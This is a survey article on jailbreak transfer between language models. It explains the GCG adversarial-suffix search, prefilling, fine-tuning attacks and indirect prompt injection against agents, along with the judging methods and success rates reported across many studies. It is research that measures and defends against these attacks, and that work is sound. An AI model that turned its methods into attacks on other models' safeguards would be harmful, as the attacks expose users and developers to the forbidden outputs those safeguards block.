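# Transfer of jailbreaks between weakly and strongly aligned language models

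## Next-token prediction, refusal and the measurement of transfer

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers usually find a jailbreak on one model and then try it on others, where it sometimes works even if a different developer made them. Often the first model has had only light safety training and the second has had extensive training. It is then unclear how well success on the weaker model predicts success on the stronger one. The attack may exploit a gap specific to the weaker model's training, which better training would close. Or it may exploit something both models share because they are language models, in which case more safety training might reduce the vulnerability without removing it. Experiments have supported both explanations, partly because researchers define "strong model" and "success"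 differently.

### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one of them according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This is next-token prediction. The probability of a whole text is then a product, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as

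P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

where x₁ to x_T are the tokens in order. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next in a very large body of text.

A model with only this training is a base model. It extends a text with whatever is likely to follow. Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which received the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied the right name and then continued with state governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Given a question about the capital of France, a base model might produce more questions about capitals. The training objective does not distinguish harmful text from harmless text.

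Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first step in turning a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train the model on example conversations with the same next-token objective used in pretraining. They compute the loss only on the replies, so the model learns to produce replies but not to predict the user's questions. Some examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, which the model learns to imitate as it does other replies.

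Preference optimisation works on whole replies. Developers collect pairs of replies to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate model to score replies on the basis of these pairs, then adjust the language model to earn higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and lowers this quantity for each pair:

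−log σ( β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

Here x is the request, y_c the preferred reply and y_r the rejected one. The model in training assigns the probabilities π, and a frozen copy from before this stage assigns π_ref. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the trained model stays to the copy. The quantity falls when the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Lambert points out that in practice both replies often lose probability, but the rejected one loses more. Some of the lost probability may go to replies that were not in the training data. The formula does not restrict where in a reply the gap between the two arises. A reply's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a large change in the first few could account for most of the gap, a pattern that researchers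 call shallow alignment.

The assistant still receives each conversation as a single sequence of tokens. A chat template builds that sequence from the messages, adding special tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. According to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*, chat models continue a sequence of tokens just as base models do. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message. In prefilling, a developer puts words after that marker, and the model continues them as its own reply. Prefilling has ordinary uses, such as forcing an answer into a fixed data format, but an attacker can use it to start a reply that the model would otherwise have refused to give.

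A model therefore generates a refusal token by token, like any other reply. Training has made words of refusal likely when a certain kind of request comes before the assistant's marker. A jailbreak changes the text before the reply so that those words become less likely.

### Preparing an attack on one model and using it on another

In a transfer attack, the attacker finds an attack on one model, the source, and tries it on another, the target. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish this from a direct attack, where the source and target are the same model. In the strict sense, an attack transfers only if it succeeds on the target without adaptation. Transfer is upward if the target is more robust than the source and downward if it is less robust.

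Transfer matters in practice because attackers do not have the same access to every model. With white-box access, they can read a model's parameters and calculate how each change to the input would alter the probability of a chosen reply, which lets them automate the search for a jailbreak. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read the replies. Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading it, but most commercial models offer only black-box access. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes how a malicious user can develop a jailbreak on an open model and immediately apply it to a closed one. The closed model's provider sees only the finished attack. The paper adds that transfer is inconsistent and hard to predict, especially against heavily safety-tuned models.

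### What counts as a strongly aligned model

The simplest test of alignment strength is to send a model plainly worded harmful requests and count the refusals. A harder test is to attack the model directly with a method that adapts to it. Two models that look equally strong on the first test can differ greatly on the second. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried the same 50 harmful requests on Meta's Llama 2-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They first sent each request once, unaltered, and a language model acting as judge found no successes on either model. They then used AutoDAN, which evolves a prompt by genetic search. By the same judge's count, it succeeded on none of the requests with Llama 2 and on 23 with Qwen3.

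Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, link this kind of difference to the training method. Among the 13 open models they studied, those with only supervised fine-tuning could refuse a range of unsafe requests but were easily jailbroken by attack strings optimised against them. The models with preference optimisation for safety were much harder to jailbreak, even by direct attack. However, human testers had also extensively attacked several of the preference-optimised models before release, so the training method was not the only difference between the two groups.

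Alignment strength can also mean that a model keeps refusing deep into a reply. A model may decline every plain request and resist automated search, yet continue a harmful answer once prefilling supplies the first words. To interpret a claim that a jailbreak transferred from a weak model to a strong one, readers need to know which test ranked the models. If the test measured only refusals of plain requests, the supposedly strong target may have been as vulnerable as the source.

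Transfer is harder to measure on commercial services, because the provider may filter the model's inputs and outputs and prepend a hidden system prompt. The provider can change these protections without retraining the model. Meade and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 but drew few conclusions from the results, because they did not know what filters and system prompts OpenAI was using, or whether it had already patched the models against this kind of attack. A successful attack on a closed service is easier to interpret than a failed one, because it got past the model and any surrounding protections, whereas a failed attack may never have reached the model.

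### Judging whether an attack worked

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced the forbidden behaviour. Many studies instead report the share of requests for which at least one of several attempts succeeded.

Early studies often used a list of refusal phrases as the judge. If a reply contained none of them, it counted as a success. The method is cheap and anyone can repeat it exactly, but Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls it a weak proxy for compliance, because a reply can avoid every phrase on the list and still give the attacker nothing useful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a graded judge to deal with this. A language model reads the original request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and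 how convincing it is. The two ratings run from 1 to 5, and the method rescales them to run from 0 to 1 before combining them:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

When a model refuses, the StrongREJECT judge sets "refused" to 1, which makes the whole score 0. An incoherent answer also scores close to 0. Souly and colleagues compared the scores of several judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies, all on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, phrase matching overstated success by 0.48, while the StrongREJECT judge overstated it by 0.01.

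The choice of scoring method can move an attack from the top of a ranking to the bottom. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks, including one that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. They tried 50 requests on each of three models. By phrase matching, the translation attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases, the best result of the eight. A graded judge with StrongREJECT's instructions found only 4 successes, the worst result. The team read the final replies from Vicuna, one of the three models, and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

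Graded judges also make mistakes. Mu compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets, and StrongREJECT agreed with the humans in 89.5% and 93.0% of cases. JADES, which breaks a request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each, agreed in 92.3% and 95.2%. The developers of JADES had built one of the datasets, which might have favoured it, but it also had the highest agreement on the other.

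Small judging errors matter most when they fall unevenly across models, and a transfer study always compares models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it misses more real successes on one and counts more failures as successes on the other. The expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%, so the systems appear to differ in safety even though only the judge's errors differ.

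A graded score also depends on both the model's willingness to answer and its ability to answer well. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its safety behaviour, so any fall in the score had to come from poorer answers. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusal in other models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers the most. A transferred attack may therefore score low because the target refused or because it complied but answered badly. These two causes are especially easy to confuse in downward transfer if the less robust model is also the less capable one.

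### One reply or the best of several

Language models normally choose tokens partly at random, so the same input can bring a refusal once and an answer the next time. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, one attempt almost always fails, but at least one of 392 attempts succeeds about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier study used that many replies per request for its own method, which it reported as succeeding on 89% of requests. In the same comparison, the rival method had one reply per request and succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the two figures measure different things and cannot show which attack is better.

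Repeating a request can succeed even without an attack. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 unaltered requests once, none succeeded. They then sent each request 100 times, and all 50 succeeded according to phrase matching, or half according to the graded judge. A transfer rate based on the best of many replies therefore needs to be compared with the success rate of the unaltered requests, repeated equally often. Meade and colleagues make a similar comparison by subtracting the success rate without the attack from the rate with it, though they take only one reply per request.

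Angell and colleagues study transfer across 20 open models. They sample ten replies to each input and score them with StrongREJECT. The average score measures the jailbreak's strength, and the highest score measures its success. In their main analysis, an attack succeeds on the target if the highest score is at least 0.5. This criterion suits a determined attacker who can try again, because only one of the ten replies has to reach the threshold.

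Even a carefully measured attack success rate describes only the tested configuration of the attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found in two families of attack that the best single configuration failed on some requests where others succeeded. When one attack string fails to transfer, another from the same method may still succeed.

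An invented example shows how far these choices can move a result. Suppose an attack works on a source model for 100 requests, and a researcher tries it unchanged on a target. The target always gives a useful answer to 5 of them. For another 20, each reply has a 10% chance of being useful and is otherwise an explicit refusal. For 30 requests the target always restates the question, without refusing and without providing anything, and it always refuses the remaining 45. If the graded judge makes no mistakes, the expected transfer rates are these:

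| Judge | One reply per request | Best of ten replies |
|---|---|---|
| Graded judge | 7% | 18% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 37% | 48% |

The target's behaviour is the same in all four cells. The 30 empty replies account for the difference between the rows, and the 20 requests with an occasional useful answer account for the difference between the columns. If the target would have answered the first 5 requests without any attack, subtracting that baseline lowers every figure by five percentage points, to a range of 2% to 43%. If the researcher had started with 200 requests and the attack had failed on both models for the other 100, each rate over all 200 would be half as large.

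A judge that occasionally accepts useless replies widens the gap between the rates measured with one reply and with ten. Suppose the graded judge wrongly accepts 1% of useless replies, independently each time. With one reply per request, the measured rate rises from 7% to about 8%. With the best of ten, it rises from 18% to about 26%, because the judge has ten chances per request to make that mistake.

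## Attack strings found on Vicuna: the 2023 transfer claim and its re-test on 13 models

Before 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, and automated searches had little success against chat models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described a search that uses an open model to find an adversarial suffix, a short string to append to a harmful request. Suffixes they found on small open models also worked on commercial chatbots whose parameters they could not read. According to Meade and colleagues, this led people to believe that such strings transfer easily between models. They tested 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent, and that it almost always failed when the target had gone through preference optimisation for safety.

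### A search for an agreeing first sentence

The attacker leaves the request as it is and adds about 20 tokens, which usually read as nonsense. The search tries to find the suffix that minimises

L(s) = −log P(t | x, s) = −[log P(t₁ | x, s) + … + log P(t_n | x, s, t₁, …, t_n₋₁)]

Here x is the request, s is the suffix, and t₁ to t_n are the tokens of a target sentence in which the assistant agrees to help and restates the request. L falls as the model gives that sentence more probability. The search replaces one suffix token at a time, because tokens are discrete and cannot be adjusted gradually. At each step, it uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would lower L, calculates L exactly for a sample of them, and keeps the best one. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps of this method, which they call Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

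The target sentence restates the request and ends before any harmful content begins. This avoids the problems with two alternatives that Zou and colleagues considered. If the target were a complete harmful answer, the model might assign higher probability to many other answers, and the suffix would fit only one request. If the target were just the first word, a suffix could succeed by making the model drop the request and agree to something harmless, such as telling a joke.

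The search therefore relies on the model to produce the rest of the reply. Once the reply opens with the agreeing sentence, the model is much more likely to continue with an answer than a refusal, because it predicts the next token from a context in which the assistant has already accepted the task. This works only if safety training does little to make the model switch to a refusal after it has started to comply. Later experiments tested this condition directly.

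Zou and colleagues searched for one suffix that worked on many requests by summing the loss over 25 requests, adding each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They could also sum the loss over several models, hoping that a suffix that worked on all of them would work on others. When they found and tested a suffix on the same model, it succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests for Vicuna-7B and 84% for Llama 2-7B.

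### The transfer rates of 2023

For the transfer tests, Zou and colleagues ran the search twice on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and once on those two models plus Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. Vicuna and Guanaco are open chat models without preference optimisation for safety. The team then tried the three resulting suffixes, and a fourth made by joining them, on 388 new requests to commercial models. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded.

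| Target | Request alone | Instruction to open with agreement | Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of the four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

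The last column gives the main results, although the paper's text reports slightly different figures for OpenAI's models, including 53.6% for GPT-4. These rates count a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked on it. For PaLM-2, the team also checked eight replies per suffix, so a single request could have up to 32 chances to succeed. None of the three short suffixes reached a 50% success rate on any commercial model. They still did far better than a plain instruction to begin the reply with agreement, which had no effect on three of the five models.

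The rates differ greatly between targets, and Zou and colleagues suggested that Vicuna's origin might explain why GPT-3.5 was the easiest. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which makes it roughly a distilled copy of GPT-3.5. In image recognition, attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. If the same holds for language models, the rate on Claude 2 might have been low only because nobody had searched for suffixes on a copy of Claude. Zou and colleagues proposed testing this by making distilled copies of Claude and GPT-4. They report that suffixes found on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average transfer to a group of black-box models, but an average over several targets does not show whether the gain came from Claude.

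They also noted that Claude's chat interface seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model. They pointed out that the suffixes had some success on models from several developers with different training methods, and suggested that models trained on similar text may share this weakness. If so, better safety training would have to overcome a weakness that comes from pretraining.

The models seem to share the weakness only partly. During their search on four models, the transfer rate to black-box models rose for roughly the first half of the steps and then began to fall, while the loss on the source models levelled off. The later steps were probably fitting the suffix to quirks of Vicuna and Guanaco.

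### The same search on 13 open models

Six of the 13 open models that Meade and colleagues tested had gone through RLHF or DPO for safety: Google's Gemma 2B and 7B, Meta's Llama 2-7B and 13B, and the α and β versions of Starling-7B. The other seven were Vicuna-7B and 13B, Guanaco-7B and 13B, Koala-7B, MPT-7B and OpenChat-3.5-7B.

Their measure, ΔASR, is the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, with negative values counted as zero. The subtraction matters for models such as Koala, which gave harmful replies to 32% of the requests in one test set even without a suffix. Llama-Guard, a model trained to classify harmful content, judged the replies. For each source model or group of source models, the team ran three separate searches on 25 requests and tested the resulting suffixes on the same 25. Each average covers 75 replies, so a single reply accounts for 1.3 percentage points.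 Testing on the same requests favours the attacker, because the suffixes do not have to generalise to new ones.

Meade and colleagues first found suffixes on the three groups of source models from 2023: Vicuna-7B alone, the two Vicuna models, and those two with the two Guanaco models. The average ΔASR was close to zero on all six preference-optimised models. Suffixes from two of the three groups had some effect on MPT-7B, and those found only on Vicuna had some effect on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. OpenChat resisted them even though it was not preference-optimised for safety.

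Two other search methods gave similar results: BEAST, which builds a suffix token by token without using gradients, and AutoDAN. The AutoDAN paper reported a 6.35% success rate on Llama 2-7B for prompts found on Vicuna-7B. Meade and colleagues repeated this test, using phrase matching to judge success, and found no successes.

They then searched for suffixes on the preference-optimised models themselves, to see whether a stronger source would produce stronger suffixes. The table shows the average ΔASR, in percentage points, for the two models in each family.

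| Models A and B | A's suffixes on A | A's suffixes on B | B's suffixes on B | B's suffixes on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B and 7B | 50.7 | 13.3 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2-7B and 13B | 29.3 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Starling α and β | 40.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 48.0 |

Llama 2 is the clearest case of suffixes failing to transfer within a model family. The suffixes found on Llama 2-7B worked for 22 of 75 replies on that model and for none on Llama 2-13B, which suggests that they were specific to the 7B model. The suffixes found on Llama 2-13B also failed on the 7B model, but this is weaker evidence because they worked for only 3 of 75 replies on the 13B model itself.

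Llama 2-7B was also very resistant to suffixes from outside its family. In the detailed results, it gave no harmful reply in 1,125 attempts across the 15 sources or groups of sources that did not include it.

Starling α was less resistant. Suffixes from Starling β raised its harmful replies by 48.0 points, more than suffixes found on Starling α itself. Suffixes from OpenChat raised them by 54.7 points, and by 45.3 points on 25 requests not used in the search. This was upward transfer, since Starling α had preference optimisation for safety and OpenChat did not, although direct attack had worked almost as well on Starling α (40.0 points) as on OpenChat (53.3). The two models use the same chat template, and Meade and colleagues gave them the same system message. The finding that suffixes do not transfer to preference-optimised models holds much better for Llama 2 than for Starling α.

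### DistilLlama2: a student that learned to refuse

The difference between refusing plain requests and resisting attack is clearest in a model that Meade and colleagues trained themselves. They wanted to know whether a model could inherit the robustness of Llama 2-7B's chat version by imitating its replies. They fine-tuned the base version on user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, paired with the chat version's replies. The resulting model, DistilLlama2-7B, used the same chat template and system message as the chat version.

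On plain harmful requests, the student was almost as safe as the teacher. Across five test sets with 443 requests in all, DistilLlama2 gave one harmful reply and the teacher gave none. Averaged over the five sets, 0.20% of DistilLlama2's replies were harmful, compared with 1.02% of Starling β's.

Suffixes optimised on DistilLlama2 reached a high ΔASR within the first few steps of the search. After 100 steps, ΔASR was at least 40 points for DistilLlama2 and still zero for its teacher. ΔASR also rose quickly for other fine-tuned models, including Saferpaca-7B, which had been trained on a dataset with 2,000 safety examples and gave harmful replies to only about 2% of plain requests, averaged over the five sets.

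Imitation teaches a model to reproduce its teacher's replies to the kinds of messages in the training data. DistilLlama2 learned to refuse harmful requests, but ordinary conversations contain few strings that resemble an optimised suffix. The training objective did not require the student to match the teacher on such inputs. The student evidently could not learn whatever made the teacher harder to attack from the teacher's replies alone.

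DistilLlama2 is also relevant to the idea that distillation explains the 2023 transfer rates. Meade and colleagues tried suffixes from 21 sources, including DistilLlama2, on Llama 2-7B. Even the best source had almost no effect, so searching on a student of the target was not enough to break it. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT outputs may still have made GPT-3.5 easier to attack through Vicuna, but GPT-3.5 may also have been less robust to begin with.

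Suffixes transferred much more readily to fine-tuned models, with Koala and Saferpaca among the most affected. They also carried over well to new requests. On four fine-tuned models (DistilLlama2, Saferpaca, Koala and SelfAlign-7B), suffixes found directly on the model worked slightly better on 25 new requests from the same dataset than on the 25 used in the search. They also worked on requests about controversial topics and hate speech, though less well on a set drawn from Anthropic's data. A suffix that fails on another model has therefore not necessarily overfitted to the requests used to find it, and may still work on many kinds of request on some models.

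### How much the training method explains

The two groups of models differ in their developers and training data, and several of the preference-optimised models also received extra human testing. Meade and colleagues removed most of these differences in one comparison. They trained two copies of Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a small base model, on the same dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, using supervised fine-tuning for one copy and DPO for the other.

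On plain requests the DPO copy was safer, with 2.76% harmful replies on average against 8.26%. But the attack search broke both copies equally quickly, and their final ΔASR was similar. Meade and colleagues think the small model or the limited data may have made the DPO training ineffective. That is plausible, but their most controlled comparison still provides no evidence that DPO itself makes a model robust. They acknowledge that data and scale may matter as well as the training method. DistilLlama2 does not settle whether the training method is responsible either, because its teacher had also gone through extensive human testing.

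Their results do not show that the 2023 experiment was wrong. They repeated part of it with the original settings: 500 search steps, 25 requests chosen at random from the original dataset, 388 new requests for testing, phrase matching to judge success, and the best of three suffixes found on the two Vicuna and two Guanaco models. For three of the models used in the search, the results were close to those of Zou and colleagues. Among the models not used in the search, the attack succeeded on 87.6% of requests to MPT-7B, compared with 65.3% in 2023. It never succeeded on Llama 2-7B, for which the original paper had reported no transfer result.

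The replication also rules out search length as an explanation for the failures. In their main experiments, Meade and colleagues searched for up to 24 hours, averaging about 1,730 steps. Zou and colleagues had found that long searches can reduce transfer, so the suffixes might have overfitted the source models. But transfer to Llama 2-7B also failed after 500 steps. Meade and colleagues conclude that the two studies differ mainly in which models they tested.

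Results on OpenAI's models support the same conclusion, though they are less certain because the services are closed. Suffixes found on the four Vicuna and Guanaco models raised harmful replies by 46.7 points on GPT-3.5 and by 1.3 points on GPT-4. In 2023, a single suffix found on the same four models had succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 29.1% of requests to GPT-4. The attack may have become less effective on GPT-4 because OpenAI patched it, as Zou and colleagues had told the company about the attack before publishing it.

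Searches on robust models also often failed to find suffixes that worked even on the source model. On the requests used in the search, Zou and colleagues reported 88% success for one suffix found on Llama 2-7B, while Meade and colleagues averaged 29.3 points over three suffixes. Part of this gap comes from the judge, since phrase matching raises Meade and colleagues' average to 44.0 points. A single successful search can also look much better than an average that includes failed ones. Some suffixes from robust models may have failed to transfer simply because they were weak.

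One result suggests that a better search might find suffixes that work on more than one model. When Meade and colleagues searched on Llama 2-7B and 13B together, two of the three suffixes produced no harmful replies on either model. The averages over all three were 18.7 and 12.0 points, so the remaining suffix must have worked on 14 of the 25 requests for the 7B model and 9 for the 13B model. So one string does work on both models, even though none of the suffixes found on only one of them transferred to the other. Meade and colleagues claim that GCG does not reliably find suffixes that transfer to preference-optimised models, but they explicitly leave open whether such suffixes exist.

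### Evidence for stronger transfer

Huang, Shah and colleagues reached a much less reassuring conclusion in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2025). Its first version, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024), describes GCG suffixes as inherently universal and transferable, even when the search uses one model and one request. They generated 50 suffixes on Llama 2, the best of which succeeded on 92% of harmful requests to that model. The same pool contained suffixes that succeeded on 86% of requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5.

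The three suffixes that Meade and colleagues had found on Llama 2-7B had no effect on Vicuna-7B. The two results are compatible, because one is an average over three suffixes and the other describes the best of 50. If each suffix had an independent 2% chance of working well on a given target, a set of three would contain at least one good suffix about 6% of the time, and a set of 50 would about 64% of the time. The average describes how a typical suffix behaves, while the best of 50 is more relevant to the risk from an attacker who can make and try many suffixes. However, such an attacker has to test the suffixes on the target to learn which one works, which is already a mild form of adaptation.

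Other researchers have also found that widely effective suffixes are rare. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a search that produced 100 suffixes, each optimised for a different request. One stood out because it worked across a wide range of requests to Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model. The researchers had trouble finding suffixes that also transferred to other models, so they analysed only that suffix on that model.

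Huang and colleagues then changed the search objective, which raised success on Llama 3 from 2% with ordinary GCG to over 56%. The same suffixes succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5, 36% to GPT-4 and 22% to GPT-4o. Their later version reports 76% for GPT-4o and 48% for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Meade and colleagues had rarely seen GCG suffixes transfer from a preference-optimised open model, such as Llama 3, to commercial models. Much of that earlier failure may therefore have come from the search method.

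Suffixes from the same search also differ in ways that help predict transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for these differences in the models' internal activations. Among the properties of a suffix, the strongest predictor was how far it moved the activations away from a direction associated with refusal. For some models, transfer also depended on how closely the request's own representation aligned with that direction. The researchers used these findings to design stronger attacks, which suggests that the correlations are not coincidental.

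### Suffix tests in 2026

Recent work confirms that models differ greatly in their resistance to GCG. *AnchorRep* (2026), which presents a defence against transferred suffixes, reports baseline results for direct attacks on undefended models. GCG succeeded on 5% of requests to Llama-3-8B and 77% of requests to Mistral. *AnchorRep* attributes the difference to Meta's RLHF training.

That resistance does not extend to every suffix attack. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates on Llama-3-8B, without added defences, of 7% for GCG and 85% for JSAA, an attack that uses a different search. A developer who tested only with GCG would have considered the model strongly aligned. Likewise, the failure of GCG suffixes on the robust models in the earlier study shows only that this kind of search did not find a successful attack.

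In a test on newer models, attack strings transferred far less often between model families than within one. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used GCG for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The strings were placed around the hidden instruction and were meant to make the agent announce that it would carry it out. An attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent then took the unauthorised action. The team searched for strings on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models, using only cases in which the attack had some success on Qwen3-4B. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

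| Model | Strings made for one task | Strings made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 each | under 2 each |

Strings made for many tasks were less successful on the source model but kept about three quarters of their effect on Qwen3-32B, compared with two fifths for the others. This fits the 2023 finding that a closer fit to the source can reduce transfer. It also shows that a string can keep some of its effect on a model many times larger than its source in the same family.

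However, Hofer and colleagues did not measure refusal of harmful requests. Many of the hidden instructions would be harmless if they came from the user, and an agent can resist them by ignoring instructions that come from anyone else. The low success rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are therefore only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, and they apply only to strings that nobody had adapted to these models. A different attack, which could query GPT-5 and revise its text, still had an average success rate under 5%, but at least one of several attempts succeeded on up to 30% of the tasks.

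A suffix can fail to transfer even between two versions of the same model. Du and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B using about 16 megabytes of added parameters. Their training steers suffix searches toward certain rare tokens and keeps the model's replies safe when those tokens appear. Suffixes found on each original model often worked on that model, but their success rate fell to zero on the retrained version. Some suffixes found on the retrained models still had a limited effect on the originals.

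This retraining was light but designed specifically to disrupt suffix attacks, so an ordinary update might not have the same effect. Du and colleagues compared it with simpler training that used the same harmful requests and schedule but taught the models only to refuse. With that training, AutoDAN's success rate fell from 29% to 14% on Llama-3-8B and from 49% to 20% on Vicuna-13B, but barely changed on Qwen2.5-7B, going from 61% to 62%.

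## How far into a response safety training reaches

Suffix searches such as GCG succeed only if a model that has begun to comply seldom switches to a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by comparing chat models with their base models. They found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply, which they called shallow safety alignment. A deeply aligned model, in their terms, can return to a refusal after a harmful beginning.

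### Comparing a chat model with its base model

Qi and colleagues used Llama 2-7B and Gemma-7B, which exist in both versions. They took 330 harmful requests from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then ran both versions of each model through these answers and compared the predictions at every position k:

D_k = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) × log [ π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

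Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the answer before position k, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two versions give every token the same probability, and it grows as the chat model gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. In both families, the divergence was much higher at the first few positions than at later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's next-token predictions were close to the base model's.

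A second test did the opposite and started base models' replies with a refusal. With no set opening, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%, as judged by GPT-4. When the reply had to begin with "I apologize", the rates fell to 14.4% and 14.1%. With "I apologize, but I cannot", they fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, about as low as the chat models' rates. Pretraining alone teaches a model that a text that begins by declining rarely goes on to comply. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its measured effect by making a few opening words likely. The Llama 2 chat model began its reply with one of two stock phrases on 96.1% of the requests, and the Gemma chat model began with a single phrase on 96.7%.

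Prefilling directly tests whether safety training reaches the later tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues fixed the first tokens of harmful answers and let Llama 2's chat version continue. Most of the increase in harmful replies came with the first 5 tokens. The rate was 42.1% with 5 tokens fixed, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

Fine-tuning attacks, which retrain a model on harmful examples, provide further evidence. Six training steps on 100 such examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the first tokens. Qi and colleagues then repeated the attack with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values but barely constrained later tokens. The rate of harmful replies was then 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is stronger evidence than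 the KL curve because the experiment intervenes on the first tokens and measures the effect on the whole reply.

### What a 99% refusal rate can hide

Suppose a base model agrees to a harmful request 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. Once it has agreed, it has a 0.1% chance of breaking off and refusing at each of the next 100 tokens, so it completes the harmful answer with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%.

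Developers train two safer models from it. Both refuse at the first token with probability 0.99. If the response instead opens by agreeing, the shallow model behaves exactly like the base model. The deep model still has a 2% chance of breaking off at each token, so it completes a 100-token answer with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. The table gives each model's chance of producing a complete harmful answer.

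| Test | Shallow model | Deep model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, one reply | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Plain request, at least one success in 100 replies | 60% | 12% |
| Attack that lowers first-token refusal from 99% to 50% | 45% | 7% |
| Agreeing opening fixed in advance | 90% | 13% |

A tester who sends 100 plain requests should expect about one harmful answer from the shallow model and none from the deep one, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. Repeated sampling and attacks on the opening of the response expose the shallow model's weakness. Llama 2 had a similar weakness. Qi and colleagues varied the settings that control randomness and obtained harmful replies to 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests.

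The example also shows why KL curves need careful reading. If the models differ only in how often they refuse, the divergence from the base model at the first token is 2.2 for both. At each later token it is zero for the shallow model and 0.04 for the deep one. Both curves would seem to collapse after the first token, yet the deep model's small remaining divergence, over 100 tokens, cuts the success of prefilling from 90% to 13%. A steep fall in KL divergence suggests shallow alignment, but prefilling is a better measure of it.

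### Training on replies that begin badly

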